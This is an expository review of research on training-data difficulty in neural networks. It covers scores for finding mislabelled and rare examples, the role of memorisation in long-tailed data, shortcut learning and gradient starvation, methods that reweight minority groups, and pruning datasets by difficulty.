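Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, measure the same conflict with one number, the area under the margin (AUM). A logit is the raw score a network gives a class before converting scores into probabilities. The margin is the logit of the recorded label minus the largest other logit, so it is negative when another class has a higher logit. The AUM is the average margin over the training epochs. If the frog labelled "ship" has margins of −3, −2, −1 and 2 over four epochs, its AUM is −1, even though the network predicts "ship" in the last epoch.

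An AUM below zero isn't enough to convict a label. On CIFAR-100 with 40 per cent wrong labels, up to 40 per cent of the correctly labelled pictures had a negative AUM. Pleiss and colleagues therefore create examples that are certainly mislabelled and see how they score:

1. Add a class that doesn't exist and move a random 1/(c + 1) of the training examples into it, where c is the number of real classes. For 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, this means about 4,091.
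2. Train the network, but stop before the learning rate first drops, when it has not yet memorised most of the difficult examples.
3. Find the AUM that 99 per cent of the examples in the false class fall below.
4. Flag every other example at or below that value, then repeat with a new false class to judge the examples that the first round used.

How well this works depends on the kind of labelling error. The table gives test error on CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent wrong labels. In the systematic case, every wrong label is the class after the true one in a fixed list.

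| Wrong labels | All data (%) | After removing flagged data (%) | Correct labels only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.3 | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| Systematic | 43.7 | 41.3 | 10.8 |

The method nearly solves the random case but fails when 40 per cent of labels are systematically wrong. If that share of the birds is labelled "dog", a network can learn from the many examples that such pictures are often labelled that way. The wrong labels then reinforce one another, unlike the isolated errors in the false class. Pleiss and colleagues expect such extreme noise to be unusual in practice, and the method worked well with 20 per cent systematic errors.

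On the original CIFAR-100, the method flagged 13 per cent of the training pictures, and removing them lowered the error from 33.0 to 31.8 per cent. Removing more or fewer pictures gave a higher error. On ImageNet, the method flagged only 2.7 per cent, and removing them made almost no difference. If 11.1 per cent of the ImageNet training labels are wrong, as in the validation labels that Guo examined, the method found at most a quarter of the errors.

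The false class also can't fully protect rare examples. A network can fit a picture in that class only by memorising it, but it may also have to memorise a blue frog if the training set has no similar pictures. The frog's AUM might then fall below the threshold even though its label is right.

### Depth with and without the label

Baldock and colleagues add a second measurement by comparing how a network processes an example with and without having trained on it. After each layer, they find the 30 training examples whose internal representations are nearest to the example's and take a vote among their labels. The prediction depth is the first layer where the vote matches the network's final answer and continues to match it in every later layer. If the votes from layer 0 to layer 5 are bird, frog, bird, ship, ship and ship, and the final answer is ship, the prediction depth is 3.

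They trained 250 networks on random 90 per cent portions of CIFAR-10, so each picture was sometimes in the training set and sometimes held out. Comparing its average depth in the two cases gives one easy group and three kinds of difficulty:

| Held-out depth | Training depth | Description | Bird pictures in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Birds flying against a blue sky |
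| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs and rare kinds |

Mislabelled pictures belong in the second row. When the frog labelled "ship" is held out, its neighbours vote "frog" from the early layers on, and the network also predicts "frog". When the network trains on the picture, its final prediction has to be "ship", but the neighbours still vote "frog" until the last layers. A rare picture tends to have a high depth whether it is held out or trained on, because it has no obvious neighbours of any class.

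This separates many wrong labels from many rare examples, but each group also contains other kinds of pictures. A correctly labelled bird that looks like an airplane is in the same row as the mislabelled pictures, and rare birds are in the same row as bad photographs. The groups are extremes of a continuous range, so most pictures don't clearly belong to any of them.

Baldock and colleagues show that the third row can be useful. For the 100 pictures nearest to that extreme, the vote after layer 4 was right 98 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for the full network. However, they used the labels to select these pictures. A low training depth already means that early votes agree with the recorded label, so some of the improvement comes from the selection.

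### Forgetting on a second dataset

Maini and colleagues instead measure when a network forgets examples it has already learned. They divide a dataset into two halves, train a network on the first until it fits every example, then continue training on the second half alone. For an example in the first half, the second-split forgetting time is the epoch in this second stage from which the network always misclassifies it.

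The ordinary frogs in the second half contradict the label "ship", so the network soon forgets that label. If the second half contains nothing like the blue frog, training on that half has little systematic effect on how the network classifies the blue frog, and the network forgets it slowly. A difficult example of a common kind has similar examples in the second half, so the network doesn't forget it.

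Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model in which different kinds of example have uncorrelated features. Each step on the second half moves the mislabelled example's score towards its true class, while the rare example's score changes only through random noise. With unlimited training the model forgets both, so the second stage separates them only if it stops before the model forgets the rare example. A very small learning rate may cause no forgetting, and a very large one may erase everything the network has learned.

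On language data, the earliest forgotten sentences included the film review "Lacks depth", which an annotator had marked as positive. All ten early-forgotten sentences that Maini and colleagues list had wrong labels. They also tested several scores on pictures with 10 per cent random wrong labels:

| Score | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting events | 0.580 | 0.300 |
| Epoch of lasting learning | 0.740 | 0.700 |
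| Share of epochs correct | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Mean probability of recorded label | 0.947 | 0.860 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning and forgetting combined | 0.958 | 0.926 |

In the paper's own figures, simple confidence was slightly better than second-split forgetting on CIFAR-10, and the share of epochs in which an example was classified correctly was better on CIFAR-100. This contradicts the paper's claim that second-split forgetting outperforms the alternatives on every dataset. The combined ranking did best on both CIFAR datasets. The correctness and confidence measures of a data map already work well for finding random errors among ordinary pictures.

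The second stage is more useful when there is a risk of removing rare examples. When Maini and colleagues removed the images learned last from CIFAR-10, accuracy fell more than when they removed images at random, so many of those images must have been useful. Removing the images forgotten first did less harm than random removal when the labels were clean, and raised accuracy when some labels were wrong.

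Their direct test of rarity is weaker. They built a dataset from CIFAR-100 in which each class had five subclasses of 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 pictures. Networks learned the small subclasses later but forgot them at about the same rate as the large ones. However, even the smallest subclass had about 16 pictures in each half, so the network kept learning about it in the second stage. The evidence for pictures with no similar examples in the dataset comes from synthetic data and the linear model.

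Networks can also forget correctly labelled examples early if they belong to a minority group. After training to distinguish horses from airplanes, one network soon forgot airplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones.

### How reliable are the scores?

Most of these scores are fairly consistent over a whole dataset. The table shows the reported correlations, which are rank correlations for AUM and the consistency score.

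| Score | Between seeds | Between architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting events | 0.89 | – |
| Epoch of lasting learning | 0.52 | – |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Area under the margin | – | 0.98 |
| Consistency score | – | above 0.91 |

The experiments in the table differ too much to show which score is best. For example, the figure for the consistency score comes from a comparison of convolutional networks only. Jiang and colleagues also found that pictures with high and low consistency scores were learned at more similar speeds with the Adam optimiser than with SGD, which makes the point at which a picture is learned less informative.

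Highly correlated scores can also be wrong about many individual examples. Kwok and colleagues averaged scores over five runs, divided CIFAR-10 into an easier and a harder half, and repeated this with five other runs. Depending on the score, between 5 and 20 per cent of the pictures changed halves. For most scores, difficult pictures varied more between runs than easy ones did, so these scores are least reliable for the pictures that most need checking. Combining the scores into one didn't reduce the variation.

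A single component dominates the scores of Kwok and colleagues, but this is compatible with the second axis of Baldock and colleagues. That axis depends on comparing training examples with held-out ones, and Kwok and colleagues scored only training examples. They leave open whether the variability in a data map measures anything similar to the second axis.

A fair comparison would test every score against each cause of difficulty separately, because a score that finds random wrong labels may be useless for finding ambiguous pictures. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) provides a taxonomy of hard examples and a shared benchmark for this.

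### Comparing networks with people

One way to test whether learning dynamics can identify ambiguous examples is to check whether people disagree about the same ones. Ren and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 pictures, each labelled by many people. They trained a network on a single label per picture and compared its predictions with the distribution of human labels. Before the network overfitted, smoothed predictions were slightly closer to that distribution than raw ones, and the difference was larger for the most difficult pictures.

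Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, asked 480 people to judge handwritten digits and artificial digits that blend two numerals. The artificial digits had been labelled by a model. For each picture, people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every numeral from 0 to 9, and each picture received about six sets of answers. People were unanimous on 60 per cent of the handwritten digits but only 19 per cent of the artificial ones. Their most common answer differed from the original label for about 3 per cent of the handwritten digits and 33 per cent of the artificial ones.

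They then trained small networks on different kinds of label and drew data maps from the last five epochs. Networks trained on the full spread of human answers mirrored human uncertainty, while those trained on the model's labels did not. Which examples look ambiguous on a map therefore depends on the training labels. A network can easily fit a model's labels for pictures that people would find confusing, and its map will then show little of that confusion.

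### The long tail

Deleting every suspicious example would be a mistake if some are the only examples of their kind. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman argues that learning may require memorising such examples. He defines a label as memorised if the algorithm predicts it after training on the example but would be unlikely to do so otherwise. For a network that fits all its training data, the memorised examples are those with low consistency scores.

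The argument applies to data with a long tail, in which many kinds are individually rare but together make up a sizeable share. Suppose 20 per cent of all pictures come from 10,000 equally rare kinds, and a training set contains 50,000 pictures. Each rare kind appears once on average, and about 3,680 of them appear exactly once. Those 3,680 kinds make up about 7.4 per cent of the test pictures. If a network can recognise a second picture of a kind after memorising the first, not memorising single examples could lower its accuracy by up to 7.4 percentage points. If the training set also contains 1,500 wrong labels, deleting every example the network has to memorise would remove more than twice as many useful examples as harmful ones.

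*SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, claims that mislabelled examples and useful examples from rare groups are statistically indistinguishable during training. This seems too strong for an ordinary frog labelled "ship", since all the other frogs in the dataset are labelled "frog". But it holds for a blue frog with no similar examples, because nothing else in the data shows whether "frog" is the right label. To check the label, someone has to look at the picture or collect more like it.

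*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that tests on image classifiers and language tasks support the long-tail theory. The language tests come from *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022). The survey adds that memorising can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that related theoretical results may not apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorisation can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

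Rare examples may come from particular groups of people. If few patients in a medical dataset belong to some ethnic group, or few voices in a speech dataset have a certain accent, a cleaning method may flag their examples only because they are unusual. Deleting them would leave the next model with even fewer examples of these groups to learn from. Pleiss and colleagues warn that automatically identifying bad data could create or amplify biases.

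Overall accuracy could easily hide the damage to small groups. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the test data and its accuracy falls from 80 to 40 per cent, the average falls by only 0.4 points. The 1.2-point improvement on CIFAR-100 after AUM cleaning would more than offset such a loss. Anyone who uses these scores to delete data should therefore have people inspect the flagged examples first, and measure accuracy separately for small groups.

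## What happens when the easiest cue is the wrong one?

Some late-learned examples are rare ones that a network needs. The network may also have learned some early examples through a shortcut, and a data map would still place those examples in the easy-to-learn region.

A model can solve some MultiNLI pairs without reading the first sentence. Because of how people collected the data, a second sentence that contradicts the first often contains a negation such as "never", as Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Just Train Twice*. Their ordinarily trained model got 94.5 per cent of contradictions right when the second sentence had a negation and 77.0 per cent when it didn't. On neutral pairs, it did worse with a negation (67.9 per cent) than without one (81.8 per cent).

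Waterbirds, a dataset of pictures of land birds and water birds, contains a similar shortcut. Most of its training pictures show land birds on land or water birds on water, and only 1.2 per cent show a water bird on land. An ordinary network correctly classified 99.3 per cent of land birds on land but only 72.6 per cent of water birds on land, the group where it did worst. This lower figure is called its worst-group accuracy. The problem is hard to see from the network's average accuracy, which was 97.3 per cent.

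A misleading cue doesn't always do harm. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured handwritten digits so that 99 per cent of the training pictures of each digit had the same colour. They also built a version of CIFAR-10 in which each type of object nearly always had the same type of image corruption. They then tested networks on pictures where the colour or corruption was unrelated to the digit or object.

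| Network must identify | Misleading cue | Accuracy after biased training (%) | Accuracy after unbiased training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.3 | 96.4 |
| Colour | Digit | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Object | Corruption | 22.7 | 80.0 |
| Corruption | Object | 98.3 | 99.6 |

The correlation is equally strong in both directions, but it does serious damage only when the cue is easier to learn than the answer.

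### One simple feature among many

A shortcut in these datasets fails on some training examples, so a network has to learn another rule to classify those correctly. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, removed that need by making each feature sufficient on its own to classify every example. In one dataset, each example had 50 features. One was linear, so a single threshold separated the two classes. The other 49 each had five bands of values, or slabs, with alternating labels, so a classifier using one of them needed four thresholds.

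To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of some features among the test examples, which broke the link between those features and the label but left the other features intact. When they shuffled the linear feature, the network did no better than guessing. When they shuffled all 49 slab features, it still separated the classes perfectly, and its scores hardly changed. The same happened with 249 slab features. Yet networks of the same design learned the slab features well when the linear one was absent.

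They repeated the test with pictures. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a CIFAR-10 automobile or truck in the other, and each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle. Four standard convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, used only the digit, even though one of these designs classified the vehicles on their own with 95.4 per cent accuracy.

A preference for the simplest feature could be harmless when all features are equally reliable. Shah and colleagues therefore made the linear feature uninformative for 10 per cent of the examples, which limited its accuracy to 95 per cent, while the slab features allowed 100 per cent. The networks still did not use the slab features, and reached 94 to 95 per cent accuracy on test data. Their training accuracy was 98 to 100 per cent, so they had memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning a rule that covered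 them. In the same way, a network could keep the colour rule for cows and camels and memorise the cows on beaches.

Shah and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network relies mainly on the simple feature when it is trained on data with one linear feature, one three-slab feature and many noise features. After a fixed number of large-batch steps, the test error is already tiny, the weights on the linear feature are larger than those on the slab feature by a factor of roughly the square root of the input dimension, and the slab weights have hardly moved. The theorem doesn't cover later training, but the few remaining errors would drive little further learning.

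Two common remedies did not help much. Ensembles average the predictions of several separately trained networks, which works best when the networks make different mistakes. Here every network relied on the same simple feature and failed on the same examples, so averaging left the accuracy unchanged. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs with small changes designed to cause errors, made the networks somewhat more robust. These networks combined several simple features but still did not use the complex ones.

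The slab features are an extreme test. On a five-slab feature, the two classes have the same mean and variance, so neither a linear rule nor a comparison of variances separates them. Few useful features of natural images are likely to be this hard for gradient descent to learn. The experiment with digits and vehicles is closer to practice, although a 0 and a 1 are about as easy to tell apart as two images can be. Both experiments measure only the network's output, so they can't rule out that its inner layers contained information about the vehicle that the last layer didn't use.

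### Why learning one feature can hold back another

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trace this neglect of useful features to the loss function. With two classes, an example with margin m (the recorded label's score minus the other's) has a cross-entropy loss of ln(1 + e^(−m)), and it pulls on the weights in proportion to

1 / (1 + e^m)

With the logistic loss, the gradient with respect to an example's margin has a magnitude of 0.50 when the margin is 0. Once a shortcut has raised the margin to 3, the magnitude is only 0.05, so the network has much less signal from that example for learning its other features.

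Suppose a linear model is trained on examples that each have a strong feature with value 3 and a weak one with value 1, both pointing to the correct label. Under gradient flow from zero weights, the strong feature supplies nine tenths of the margin throughout training. The last column shows the margin the weak feature would have reached by itself.

| Time | Margin | Pull | Part of margin from weak feature | Margin if only the weak feature existed |
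|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 4.57 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 6.90 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 4.57 |

At time 100, the strong feature contributes 6.21 to the margin and the weak feature contributes 0.69. If the strong feature points to the wrong class in a new example, the margin is −6.21 + 0.69 = −5.52, so the model misclassifies the example with high confidence. A model trained on the weak feature alone would have classified it correctly.

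The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where it describes frequent features slowing the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki and colleagues use a more general definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens with two slightly coupled features of unequal strength, in a network that is wide enough to stay in the lazy regime and is trained with cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights.

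Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on weights with a penalty on the squared outputs. This limits how far the strong feature can raise the margin and leaves more of the gradient for weaker ones. The method works only if examples differ in how much of each feature they contain. It would change nothing in the table's model, because every example has the two features in the same proportion and training can't separate them.

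Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty on the task of telling blond hair from dark in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Blond men make up only 0.85 per cent of the training pictures. The penalty raised accuracy on this group from 40.4 to 83.2 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 94.6 to 91.6 per cent. They used a variant of the penalty with four settings to tune, so the gain required more than a single change to the loss.

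In another test, colour predicted the class of a digit during training but usually pointed to the wrong class in the test pictures. Ordinary training gave 23.7 per cent accuracy, and spectral decoupling gave 68.4. The network trained with spectral decoupling still followed colour when a picture contained no digit, but it had also learned shape, which usually outweighed colour when the two disagreed. The experimenters chose the settings using the test data, however, so 68.4 per cent is optimistic.

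Starvation can also be useful. If the strong feature remains reliable in new data, the network is less likely to overfit weaker ones. The training data alone don't show whether the strong feature will remain reliable.

### Using the order to find the exceptions

If a network learns the shortcut first, its early mistakes should be on examples where the shortcut fails. Nam and colleagues saw this in the loss curves. When the misleading cue was the easier one, the loss on pictures that fitted it quickly fell to nearly zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first and began to fall only later. Several methods use this difference to find the exceptions and give them more weight, without anyone labeling the background of every training picture.

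Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side:

1. Train one network to exaggerate the bias. Its loss multiplies the usual gradient of each example by p^q, where p is the probability of the recorded label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. With q = 0.7, an example at p = 0.9 keeps 93 per cent of its gradient and one at p = 0.1 keeps 20 per cent.
2. At every step, compare each example's loss in the two networks. Its weight is the biased network's loss divided by the sum of both losses.
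3. Train the other network with these weights.

An example with a loss of 4 in the biased network and 1 in the other gets a weight of 0.8. Exaggerating the bias was essential. Accuracy on the coloured digits was 74.0 per cent with the exaggerated first network but 49.9 per cent with an ordinary one, because the ordinary network had partly learned the digits too. On CelebA, the method raised accuracy from 52.5 to 81.2 per cent on pictures that went against the usual pairing of gender and hair colour. *Gradient Starvation* wrongly lists the 81.2 per cent as a worst-group accuracy. Liu and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 77.2 per cent on CelebA and 78.0 per cent on Waterbirds for this method.

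Just Train Twice, the method of Liu and colleagues, is simpler:

1. Train an ordinary network for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect every training example it gets wrong.
3. Train a new network on the full dataset with the collected examples repeated many times.

The method's worst-group accuracy was 86.7 per cent on Waterbirds and 81.1 per cent on CelebA. The set it collected included many pictures that were not exceptions. On Waterbirds the set contained 87.5 per cent of the water birds on land, but they made up only 19.1 per cent of it. On CelebA, blond men made up 9.4 per cent. Some of the other pictures also helped. Removing the water birds on water, which are fairly rare in the dataset, lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7 per cent. Replacing each collected picture with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86 per cent. The method therefore works mainly by changing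 the balance between groups, and the choice of individual pictures within each group matters little.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, give a theory of when the groups separate. Early in the training of a wide two-layer network, the influence of a background grows in proportion to its squared strength times how many more examples of one class have it than of the other. The influence of an intended feature grows in proportion to its squared strength times the number of examples in its class. In the example with cows and camels, 950 cows and 50 camels stand on grass, so the multiplier is 900 for grass, compared with 1,000 for the shape of a cow. Grass therefore gains influence faster if its squared strength is more than 1.11 times that of the shape.

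Their method, SPARE, groups examples by the network's outputs instead of collecting its errors:

1. Train for one or two epochs.
2. Within each class, cluster the examples by the network's output. A standard measure of how well clusters separate determines their number.
3. Continue training, but draw examples from small clusters more often and examples from large clusters less often.

If the clusters for cows matched the backgrounds exactly and each cluster supplied half the draws, the network would see each cow on a beach 19 times as often as each cow on grass. Deleting 900 of the cows on grass and 900 of the camels on sand would give the same balance but leave only 200 of the 2,000 pictures.

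The table gives worst-group accuracies from the papers by Liu and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues. A range means that the two papers reported different values. Group DRO directly minimises the loss of the worst group and needs a group label for every training example.

| Method | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6–72.6 | 47.2–47.7 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 77.2 |
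| Just Train Twice | 83.1–86.7 | 81.1–81.5 |
| SPARE | 91.6 | 90.3 |
| Group DRO | 89.9–91.4 | 88.9 |

The ranking is probably reliable, but the papers' results for ordinary training on Waterbirds differ by ten points, so a gap of a few points means little. These methods also need more information than their descriptions suggest. Liu and colleagues used validation pictures with group labels to choose the length of the first run and the number of repetitions. When they chose these settings by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell to 62.5 per cent on Waterbirds and 40.6 per cent on CelebA, no better than ordinary training. However, about 119 labelled validation pictures were enough on Waterbirds.

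SPARE depends less on group labels, because the theory limits the search to the first few epochs. Yang and colleagues applied it to a subset of ImageNet with no known shortcuts and inspected the clusters by eye. They found that the network associated green leaves with insects and misclassified frogs on leaves. SPARE raised accuracy on such frogs from 80.8 to 92.3 per cent. These percentages are consistent with a test group of only 26 pictures, which would make the gain three more correct classifications, so finding the shortcut is the more useful result.

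Data maps can also reveal shortcuts in medical images. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays from two scanners. Each scanner supplied about half of the training pictures, but 270 of the 306 positive cases came from one of them. A picture from that scanner was about 7.5 times as likely to show the condition, which made the scanner a useful cue. They drew data maps of the test pictures instead of the training pictures. Three positive cases stood out with very low confidence, and all three came from the scanner with few positive cases.

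When the network was trained only on pictures from the first scanner, these three cases no longer stood out. Adding pictures from the second scanner had apparently taught it to treat that scanner as a sign of health. The evidence is thin, because the test set contained no other positive cases from the second scanner. Still, unlike average accuracy, the map pointed to a specific cause that someone could investigate.

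### When late learning has another cause

All these methods assume that the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended feature. If it isn't, the model doesn't learn the exceptions later than the other examples. When the misleading cue was harder, Nam and colleagues found that the loss curves for exceptions and other examples almost coincided. That case is harmless, but a cue about as easy as the intended feature could still do some damage without clearly separating the curves.

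The results on MultiNLI suggest a partial failure of this kind. The hardest group, neutral pairs with a negation, was only 2.2 times as common among the errors Just Train Twice collected as in the training data, compared with about 16 times for water birds on land. The method raised worst-group accuracy by 4.7 points on MultiNLI and by 14.1 on Waterbirds.

A model can also learn a group late because the group is difficult. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a preference for simple functions can harm a group that is more complex for the model than others, even when all groups are the same size and the data contain no obvious shortcut. Giving such a group extra weight may still help, but the fact that the model learned it late would not be evidence of a shortcut.

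Wrong labels are a more serious problem. Nam and colleagues compare their loss curves to Arpit and colleagues' finding that networks fit random labels late. A method that selects examples learned late will therefore collect wrong labels along with the exceptions. Suppose a training set of 10,000 pictures has 120 water birds on land and 500 wrong labels, and the early network's predictions disagree with the labels of 105 of these birds and 450 of the wrongly labelled pictures. If Just Train Twice repeats each of these pictures 50 times, the new training set contains 22,500 copies of wrongly labelled pictures and 5,250 copies of the birds. Even with all the remaining pictures included, about 60 per cent of the new training set would have wrong labels.

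Clustering would not avoid this problem, because a cow on grass labelled "camel" has the same misleading background as a real camel on grass, and both would probably end up in the small cluster. Spectral decoupling doesn't select examples, which may be why it still worked on the coloured digits, where a quarter of the labels were wrong.

Another difficulty is that when a dataset has several shortcuts, reducing a network's reliance on one can increase its reliance on another. In the UrbanCars dataset, both the background and a nearby object, such as a stop sign or a cow, predict whether a car is a city car or a country car. Yang and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell when only one of these cues was unusual. With Just Train Twice and a first run of one epoch, it fell by 8.1 points for an unusual background and 13.3 for an unusual object. With a first run of two epochs, the drops were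 23.3 and 5.3 points. With SPARE, they were 5.3 and 3.1.

### Learned but underused

The methods above change how the whole network trains. That may be unnecessary if the network has already learned the intended feature but gives it too little weight. One can test this by retraining only the last layer, a method that Yang and colleagues credit to Kirichenko and colleagues (2023). After ordinary training, one freezes every layer except the last and fits a new last layer on data with equal-sized groups. The new layer can only reweight what the frozen layers already compute.

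In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4 per cent on Waterbirds, against 62.6 per cent for ordinary training. The frozen layers must therefore have contained enough information about the birds themselves. That information may have come from ImageNet rather than Waterbirds, because the network had already been trained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird.

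The method did less well elsewhere. It scored 80.1 per cent on CelebA, compared with 90.3 for SPARE, and 44.5 per cent on UrbanCars, compared with 76.9 for SPARE. Underuse of existing features seems to explain most of the problem on Waterbirds but less of it on the other two datasets. Last-layer retraining also needs group labels for the data used to fit the new layer.

*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) trains the earlier layers on one part of the data and the last layer on another. This method compared well with group DRO and Just Train Twice. A separate split makes sense because the earlier layers, which are frozen while the last layer is retrained, may have memorised the exceptions in their own training data. The new last layer could then classify those exceptions easily and would learn little from them about the intended feature.

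Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found a possible reason for the underuse. They trained an MLP to report two features of a list of 32 binary inputs separately. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly, even for new lists, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in its last hidden layer. A plot of that layer's two largest principal components showed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature, so someone looking at it could wrongly conclude that the network had never learned the hard one.

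The easy feature took up more of the layer partly because the network learned it first. When Lampinen and colleagues taught the hard feature first, the gap between the two features narrowed but remained. A network can also represent a hard feature in more ways, for instance through intermediate results about some of the four inputs. When they counted all such patterns, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first but stayed large in those that had learned both together.

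This dominance could make a last layer rely more on the easy feature even when the hard one is available. If the easy feature has ten times the variance of the hard one in the last hidden layer, the last layer should learn to use it about ten times as fast, as in linear regression, and gradient starvation can then hold back learning of the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test this. Their networks had to output both features, whereas a network trained on Waterbirds has to classify only the bird.

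The feature a network learns fastest isn't always the one it represents most strongly. In pictures of single objects, ordinary convolutional networks learned colour fastest and represented it most strongly. ResNets also learned colour fastest and shape slowest, but represented shape most strongly. When the pictures contained three objects and each answer had only two options, the ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

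## Does choosing training data by difficulty help?

People who know which examples networks learn early can use that knowledge to prune the training data or to design a curriculum. Pruning removes some examples before training starts. A curriculum keeps them but controls when the network sees them, usually with the easy ones first. Researchers sometimes conflate the two, because a curriculum that never reaches the hardest examples is a form of pruning.

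### Removing the easy examples

Toneva and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training pictures by how often a network forgot them, removed the least forgotten ones, and trained a new ResNet-18 on the rest. The new network did about as well with 30 per cent of the pictures removed as with the full set, and lost less than 0.2 per cent in accuracy with 35 per cent removed. When they removed pictures at random, accuracy fell quickly. They could remove 80 per cent of MNIST, and 50 per cent of a version of MNIST with shuffled pixels. They could remove more of a dataset when it had more examples the network never forgot.

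In another test, Toneva and colleagues removed 5,000 pictures at a time from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy fell more when the removed pictures had been forgotten more often, except at the very top of the ranking. The most forgotten pictures were less useful, and some seemed to do harm. The researchers suspect that these were outliers or had wrong labels.

Counting forgetting events takes a long training run. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed a score that is available after a few epochs:

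EL2N(x, y) = average over networks of ‖p − y‖

Here p is the list of class probabilities, y is a list with 1 for the recorded label and 0 elsewhere, and the bars denote the length of the difference. If a network gives 0.9 to the recorded label and 0.1 to one other class, the length is 0.14. If it swaps those probabilities, the length is 1.27. Paul and colleagues averaged scores over ten networks because scores from a single network worked less well. Removing the easier half of CIFAR-10 according to these scores slightly improved test accuracy, and removing the easiest quarter of CIFAR-100 did not reduce it.

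They also tested whether the highest-scoring pictures were the best to keep. They trained on 40 per cent of CIFAR-10 at a time, moving this window up the ranking. Accuracy rose until the window included the hardest pictures, and the best window left out about 500 of these. When 10 per cent of the labels were random, the best window left out more.

The original version of *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* also claimed that a related score, the length of the loss gradient averaged over networks, could identify useful pictures before any training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, could not reproduce this result. Kirsch showed that for a linear classifier, the expected gradient length before training is proportional to the length of the input vector, so the score depends mostly on the size of the pixel values, not on how hard the picture is to classify. On CIFAR-10,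 the score and the input length were strongly correlated, and pruning by either was no better than random pruning.

Kirsch traced the error to a software library. When a program requested the weights saved at step 0, the library treated the zero as a missing value and loaded the latest weights instead, so the supposedly untrained networks had already been trained. Paul and colleagues have since withdrawn the claim, although the discussion in the corrected paper still mentions pruning at initialisation. Kirsch reproduced their EL2N results, and the gradient score also worked once networks had trained for some epochs.

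### Hard examples when data are plentiful, easy ones when they are scarce

These experiments all started with a full dataset. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when there is less data to begin with. In their model, a perceptron learns a flat boundary from random points in a high-dimensional space, each labeled by which side of the boundary it lies on. The closer a point is to the boundary, the harder it is. Keeping the hardest points works much better than random pruning when there are many points per dimension, but worse when there are few, in which case it is better to keep the easiest.

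A geometric example explains the case with plenty of data. Suppose the true boundary in a plane is a vertical line through the origin, and the learner has to find its angle. An easy training point, one unit up and 0.5 to the right, rules out lines that tilt more than 27 degrees to the right, since they would put the point on the wrong side. A hard point at the same height but only 0.05 to the right rules out tilts of more than 3 degrees. If the learner already knows the angle to within 10 degrees, the easy point adds nothing, but the hard one narrows the range.

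With few examples, the learner doesn't have a rough boundary to refine. Hard examples of the two classes barely differ in the direction that separates the classes, and they differ by chance in all the others. A rough calculation shows the effect for a learner that uses the difference between the two class averages as its direction, with 200 examples in 200 dimensions. If every example lies 1.5 standard deviations from the boundary, the direction is off by about 34 degrees and the learner misclassifies 19 per cent of new points. If every example lies only 0.1 standard deviations away, the direction is off by 84 degrees and the error is 47 per cent, hardly better than guessing.

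Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They suggest that earlier researchers missed it by starting from large datasets.

Their theory also predicts how much pruning could help. Test error usually falls slowly as datasets grow, and cutting it from 3 to 2 per cent may take ten times as much data. In the model, the error can instead fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, as long as the fraction kept shrinks as the original dataset grows. This depends on ranking the examples very accurately. If the boundary used to rank them is 10 degrees off, keeping less than 24 per cent of a large dataset brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46 per cent.

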